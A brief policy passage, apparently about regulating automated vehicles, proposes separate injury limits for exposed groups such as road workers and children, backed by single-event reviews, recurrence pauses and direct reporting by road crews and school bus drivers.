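Regulators could set separate limits for the groups most exposed, so that a drop in passenger injuries would not offset greater danger to road workers or children. Small groups would usually have too few events for a rate limit to be useful, so their protection would depend mainly on single-event reviews, recurrence pauses, and a direct way for people such as road crews and school bus drivers to report what they see.
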